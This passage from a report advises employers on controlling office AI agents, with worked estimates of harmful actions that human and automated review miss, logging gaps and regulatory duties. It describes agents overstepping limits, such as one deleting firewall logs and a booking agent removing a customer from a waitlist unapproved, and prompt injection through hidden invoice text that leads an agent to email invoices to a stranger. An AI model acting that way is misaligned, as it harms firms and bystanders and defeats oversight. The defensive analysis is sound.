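| Say what the agent may and may not touch | Evidence from coding | In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Claude Code never overreached when the request stated the limits |
| Report anything odd at once | Evidence from phishing | Interactive training increased reporting by 37% |
| Compare each proposed action with the original request | Some evidence, mostly judgement | People approved fewer unsafe actions when the prompt included their instruction and a log, but nobody has tested teaching the habit |
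| Check results against a separate record, such as a supplier's statement | Some evidence, mostly judgement | People who know a task get better results from agents, but they still miss errors |
| Work on copies, and connect only the folders a task needs | Judgement | A copy would have saved the law professor's notes from deletion |
| Phone a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details | Judgement | This can stop the fraud whether the false details fooled the agent or the bookkeeper |

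Evidence shows that an agent behaves better when the user states limits on what it may do, but it is unknown whether people trained to state limits still do so months later. A firm could make this easier by putting the limits in a saved request that everyone reuses.

Training can't reliably teach people to recognise prompt injection. Technical experts did no better than other people at noticing compromised agents, and a bookkeeper can't see instructions written in white text on a white invoice. She should still know that prompt injection exists, so that she understands why the agent shouldn't be able to send email freely.

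## What must the employer control and monitor?

A bookkeeper can learn why an agent shouldn't send email freely, but her employer usually decides whether it can. The employer also has to deal with the consequences of any harmful actions that she and the software both miss. A rough calculation can indicate how many such actions there might be.

### Twenty harmful actions a month

Suppose ten people in an accounts department use agents, under these assumptions:

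- The agents take 40,000 actions a month in total. That is about 190 per person per working day, or 19 instructions if each leads to ten actions, as in Claude Code.
- One action in 2,000 is harmful. This is a guess.
- Either a person or automated review checks every action. In practice, agents can usually read files without a check.
- People catch 13.6% of harmful actions and automated review catches 89%, as in Anthropic's test with planted commands.
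- Automated review blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did with Anthropic's own employees.

The agents would then take 20 harmful actions a month. People would let about 17 of them through, and automated review would let about 2 through. Automated review would also block about 160 harmless actions, or 16 per person.

All three rates come from coding, so they could be well off for an accounts department. This table shows how many harmful actions would get through each month under other assumptions:

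| Catch rate | Where it comes from | If 1 in 500 is harmful | If 1 in 2,000 is harmful | If 1 in 20,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | Paid testers reading commands | 69 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 19% | Automated review of vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 65 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 59.6% | People reading plain descriptions (Yan) | 32 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 83% | Automated review of real overreach by coding agents | 14 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
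| 89% | Automated review of planted commands | 9 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Automated review does barely better than the paid testers when requests are deliberately vague, so clear instructions could matter as much as who does the checking.

The number of false alarms stays at about 160 however rare the harm is. With 20 harmful actions a month, about one block in ten would be justified. With two, about one block in 90 would be, and staff might reasonably assume that every block is a mistake.

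Having people approve everything would also take about 180 hours a month, or more than two working days per person. This assumes 40,000 approvals at 16 seconds each, the median for the plainest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study. People would rush the approvals or turn the prompts off.

If half the harmful actions can be undone, the number that are permanent falls from 17 to about 9 with human review, and from 2 to about 1 with automated review. This assumes that someone notices every reversible action in time to undo it. If people notice only half of them in time, 13 harmful actions become permanent with human review and 1.7 with automated review.

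The employer can also prevent some actions. If a quarter of the 20 harmful actions were emails and the connector had no permission to send email, 15 would remain, and no one would have to catch the other five. With automated review, and with half of the harmful actions that got past it reversible, fewer than one a month would be permanent. The true number would probably be higher, because an action that gets past automated review may also be hard for people to notice.

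These counts treat a misfiled invoice and a leaked payroll as equally bad. An employer should care much more about the second.

### Who does the work?

The times below are rough estimates for the ten-person department, not measurements.

| Control | Who operates it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | Administrator | Two hours to set up, then an hour a month to keep up with changes to the product |
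| Approved connectors | Administrator, with the head of the team | Half an hour per connector |
| Separate accounts for agents | Administrator of each service | An hour per service, and a few minutes whenever access changes |
| Spending and sending limits | Whoever manages the bank account and email | Two hours, plus some delayed payments and messages |
| Second approval of irreversible actions | A colleague who knows the work | A minute or two each |
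| Logs | Administrator to collect them, head of the team to review them | A day or more to set up, then two hours a month |
| Backups | Administrator or IT provider | Half a day to set up, then half an hour a quarter to test |
| A way to report trouble | One named person | Almost none until something goes wrong |

This takes several days of work at the start and perhaps half a day a month afterwards, not counting second approvals. For a company with an IT department, that would be little extra work.

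### Settings and connectors

With managed settings, an administrator can make a choice once for the whole firm. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* lists the choices for its office agent, Cowork. For most organisations, Cowork and its built-in browser are on unless the administrator turns them off. Staff can also use auto mode ("Automatically approve") unless the administrator removes it.

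One stricter default prevents staff from giving a connector standing permission to make changes, so they have to approve actions such as sending email in each new task. Only the administrator can lift this restriction, so a bookkeeper who is tired of prompts can't turn it off. However, the approval seems to cover a whole task rather than a single message, so approving one reply to a supplier might cover the other eleven.

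Administrators can make "Manually approve" the default for new tasks, but staff can still switch modes during a session, and anyone who has already picked a mode keeps it.

Restricting the connector itself is more reliable. Administrators can switch off individual actions so agents can read the ledger but not change it, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. The restriction applies to the whole organisation, which may be inconvenient if one experienced person needs more access. On Enterprise plans, administrators can also turn Cowork on for only some teams.

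Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used managed settings to make automated review the default in Claude Code for all 550 employees. In a customer story for Anthropic, Vorwerck reports that people in every function have the tool, which connects to systems such as Salesforce and Zendesk. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. He said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without any record of what the agents do.

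So one administrator can change a setting for hundreds of people, many of them presumably not programmers. The story doesn't show whether the change made them safer, because Anthropic chose which customers to feature and gives no count of harmful actions before or after the change. Garner also had engineers to build standard workflows and collect usage records.

The other companies in Vorwerck's story rely on engineers too. Gusto, the payroll company, sends its connector traffic through a server that restricts what the tools can do and inspects prompts. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands and use automated review for the rest.

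### Separate accounts, limits and a second approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical case that could easily happen in an accounts department. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

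If the agent had had its own account with narrower permissions, the attacker would have gained much less access. A separate account also makes mistakes easier to investigate. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's login, the ledger's history may show the agent's entries as hers.

Anthropic's group spend limits cap what each team spends on Claude, not what the agents pay suppliers. To stop an agent from paying a false £9,000 invoice, the firm needs a limit at its bank or payment service. A cap on outgoing email, such as 20 messages an hour, wouldn't stop the first bad message but could stop the agent from sending it to every customer.

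Many firms already require a second person to approve payments and other irreversible actions. This works well only if both people pay attention. If each independently caught 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's test, together they would catch only about 25%. With Yan's figure of 59.6%, they would catch about 84%. These estimates are optimistic because each person may assume the other has checked properly.

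The firm therefore has to keep second approvals rare. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person through Slack. In the worked example, the other 10% would be 4,000 approvals a month. An accounts department would need a much shorter list of actions that need a person's approval, perhaps new payees, changed bank details, bulk exports and permanent deletions. It could also approve the week's payments as one batch, with any changed bank details at the top.

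Backups and reporting matter most after something has gone wrong. An agent's account shouldn't be able to delete the backups, and somebody should occasionally restore one to check that it works. Staff also need to know whom to tell and how to stop the agent. In Cowork, new network settings apply only to new sessions, so an administrator who cuts off internet access still has to stop the session that is causing the trouble.

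### Have the gaps in logging closed?

Syracuse University switched off Cowork mainly because Anthropic kept no central record of what the agent did. The university would have needed that record to investigate an incident or check for misuse. Anthropic has dealt with several of the university's other objections, mainly for customers on its Enterprise plan.

| Concern in February 2026 | Enterprise plan now | Team plan now |
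|---|---|---|
| No central record of sessions | Mostly closed: administrators can retrieve transcripts, in beta | Open, unless the firm collects activity records itself |
| History stored on users' own computers | Partly closed: administrators can retrieve it but not delete it | Open for sessions on users' computers |
| One on/off switch for everyone | Closed: access by group | Open |
| No central control of plugins | Closed | Closed |
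| Unfinished product | Closed: general release in April | Closed |
| Users may connect sensitive folders, and files may contain hidden instructions | Open | Open |

The biggest change was to Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets customers' software retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. These records now include the prompts, responses and tool activity from Cowork sessions, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026) dates the change to 11 August and points out that a log of an agent's actions doesn't show whether the agent should have had access.

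Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes other limits. For a session on a user's computer, the transcript shows what Claude received and returned, not what happened on the device. It also replaces PDFs and images with a placeholder. Suppose an agent has emailed three months of invoices to a stranger because of white text in a PDF invoice. An investigator could find the email in the transcript but not the PDF's contents, so the firm would need the original invoice to work out what had happened.

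The transcripts are themselves sensitive, because Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in them. Sessions that ended before the firm turned on the Compliance API won't appear, so turning it on after an incident is too late. Only the organisation's Primary Owner can turn it on, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*.

Firms on the Team plan don't get these transcripts. They can have Cowork send records of its actions, including whether a person approved each one, to monitoring software they run themselves. But according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Cowork sends no records until an administrator sets this up. If an incident occurs at a small firm on the default settings, the only record may therefore be on the laptop of the person who was using the agent.

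Even complete logs are of little use unless someone reads the right parts. If the head of the accounts team checked 200 of the month's 40,000 actions at random, she would have only about an 8% chance of seeing any of the 17 harmful actions that human reviewers missed. She would do much better to check every changed bank detail, every message to a new recipient and every large export, which might also come to 200 actions. The agent should have no way to alter the log. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs.

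### Firms with no IT staff

The 15-person heating company can't spare days for all this. According to TechInformed, large companies have data teams, while at most small ones someone looks after the customer records "between other responsibilities".

The vendor can run the controls that work the same way for every customer, such as the sandbox and automated review. Anthropic also blocks a list of high-risk websites when Claude uses a browser. It could help small firms more by keeping a basic log for them, since they are the least likely to run monitoring software.

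An outside IT provider could do much of the rest. Many small firms already pay one to look after their email and laptops. The provider could create the agent's accounts, switch off risky connector actions, collect the logs and test the backups. But it would need administrator rights over each client's systems, so an attacker who broke into the provider could reach all of its clients. A small firm should ask how the provider protects those rights and who there would respond if an agent went wrong outside working hours.

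Someone at the firm still has to phone Harris Ltd to confirm its new bank details. A person who works alone has no one else to approve a payment, but she can wait a day and look at the payment again before sending it to a changed account.

An owner with only an hour would probably do best to switch off sending and deleting in the connectors, then make sure the ledger and shared folders have backups. The agent can still draft replies and flag overdue invoices, which is much of the benefit. TechInformed similarly suggests small firms start with jobs like invoice review, not finance approvals or customer disputes.

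But if each employee at a small firm pays for an individual plan, the firm has no administrator and no settings to manage. It would need to move everyone to a Team plan to apply most of these controls.

### What national cyber agencies advise

The six agencies, two from the United States and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published their joint guidance on 1 May 2026. Their main advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend considering whether a simpler process would do the job, expanding access in stages, and requiring human approval at important steps.

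The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to decide who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it before connecting it to real systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. At the heating company, the owner may fill all five roles, but it would still help to write down who can stop the agent while the owner is on holiday.

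On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice written partly for small businesses, after ABC News reported on an agent that booked gym classes for its user. The agent changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user hadn't approved either step. The agency recommends that people review and approve what agents do, especially when other people or outside services are involved.

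The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, and plans to replace it with formal guidance (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). It recommends that organisations block network connections they have not approved, give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and be able to halt an agent immediately (SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*). DIGIT notes that the advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments agents run in, so for an accounts team it is more useful as a list of questions to ask a vendor.

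None of this guidance is binding, and few buyers of office agents could follow the May advice in full. Supplier invoices contain bank details and prices, so they are hardly "non-sensitive". A firm that followed the advice exactly wouldn't use Cowork for the invoice task. The agencies wrote partly for defence and critical infrastructure, where such caution makes sense. A small firm might reasonably accept more risk with its invoices, but probably not with its payroll.

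Researchers broadly agree on the methods for managing agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting on a 2026 conference in Singapore, list ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), auditability and human oversight. They conclude that no single company can make agents safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, cloud providers and the organisations that use them. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so getting people to use those methods is much of the problem.

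### Duties under the EU AI Act

Besides the duty to support AI literacy, the EU's AI Act places stricter duties on organisations that use "high-risk" systems. Most office work, such as entering supplier invoices, falls outside this category, but an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk.

Under Article 26 of the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

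- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities if it poses a serious risk
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

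These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The law requires the person overseeing an agent to have authority, so a junior recruiter who reviews the agent's shortlist but isn't allowed to overrule it doesn't provide the required oversight. A recruitment agency on the Team plan might have trouble keeping six months of logs if its sessions are stored on employees' laptops. If the agency uses a general-purpose agent to rank applicants, and the vendor never intended that use, it may take on the much heavier duties of a provider.

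### Start with reversible work, but don't stop there

The best reason to start with read-only or reversible tasks is that the firm can learn how the agent behaves before a mistake can do much harm. If the agent drafts replies for a month and the bookkeeper sends them herself, she sees what it would have sent. The firm could then let it enter invoices in a copy of the ledger, and later in the real one, with a backup.

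A short trial is weak evidence that harmful actions are rare. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a trial of 1,000 actions has about a 61% chance of containing none. The firm would need about 6,000 actions without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000. In the worked example, that would take one person six weeks, and somebody would have to check every action. So a good trial is a reason to allow the next reversible task, but not to remove the limits on payments.

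Read-only access isn't harmless either, unless the firm also restricts the agent's web access.

The main objection to strict limits is that they drive people to tools the employer doesn't control. There is some evidence for this among programmers. Anthropic reports that constant permission prompts were pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, although Anthropic was promoting automated review as the solution. Zhong and colleagues also found reports of people turning off sandboxes that got in their way. A bookkeeper may not know how to turn off a sandbox, but she can open a personal account with another vendor in a few minutes.

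It is uncertain how often office staff use unapproved agents. TechInformed lists employees bypassing approved tools as a warning sign, but gives no figures. A useful survey would need separate questions about agents and chatbots, because pasting a paragraph into ChatGPT is much less risky than connecting ChatGPT to the firm's mailbox. The employer's logs won't show how common this is, since Anthropic's session transcripts cover only people signed in with their Enterprise account.

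In the worked example, about 2.2 harmful actions a month get through automated review. If stricter limits halved that to 1.1, but one of the ten people moved to an unapproved agent that relies on permission prompts, that person alone would let through about 1.7 at a 13.6% catch rate. The total would then be 2.7, higher than before the stricter limits.

The result depends on which tool the person moves to. If the unapproved agent has automated review as good as the employer's, the total would be only about 1.2, and the stricter policy would still be better. But the employer would have no record of what that agent did and might have no backup of what it changed.

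Employers can reduce this risk without dropping their limits. An administrator can usually see which outside apps have access to the firm's mailboxes and shared files, and can block new ones. But blocking works better if the approved agent is good enough that few people want another. Staff also need quick answers when they ask for more access. If the bookkeeper asks on Monday to let the agent file attachments and gets an answer on Tuesday, she has much less reason to connect the inbox to an agent on her personal account.
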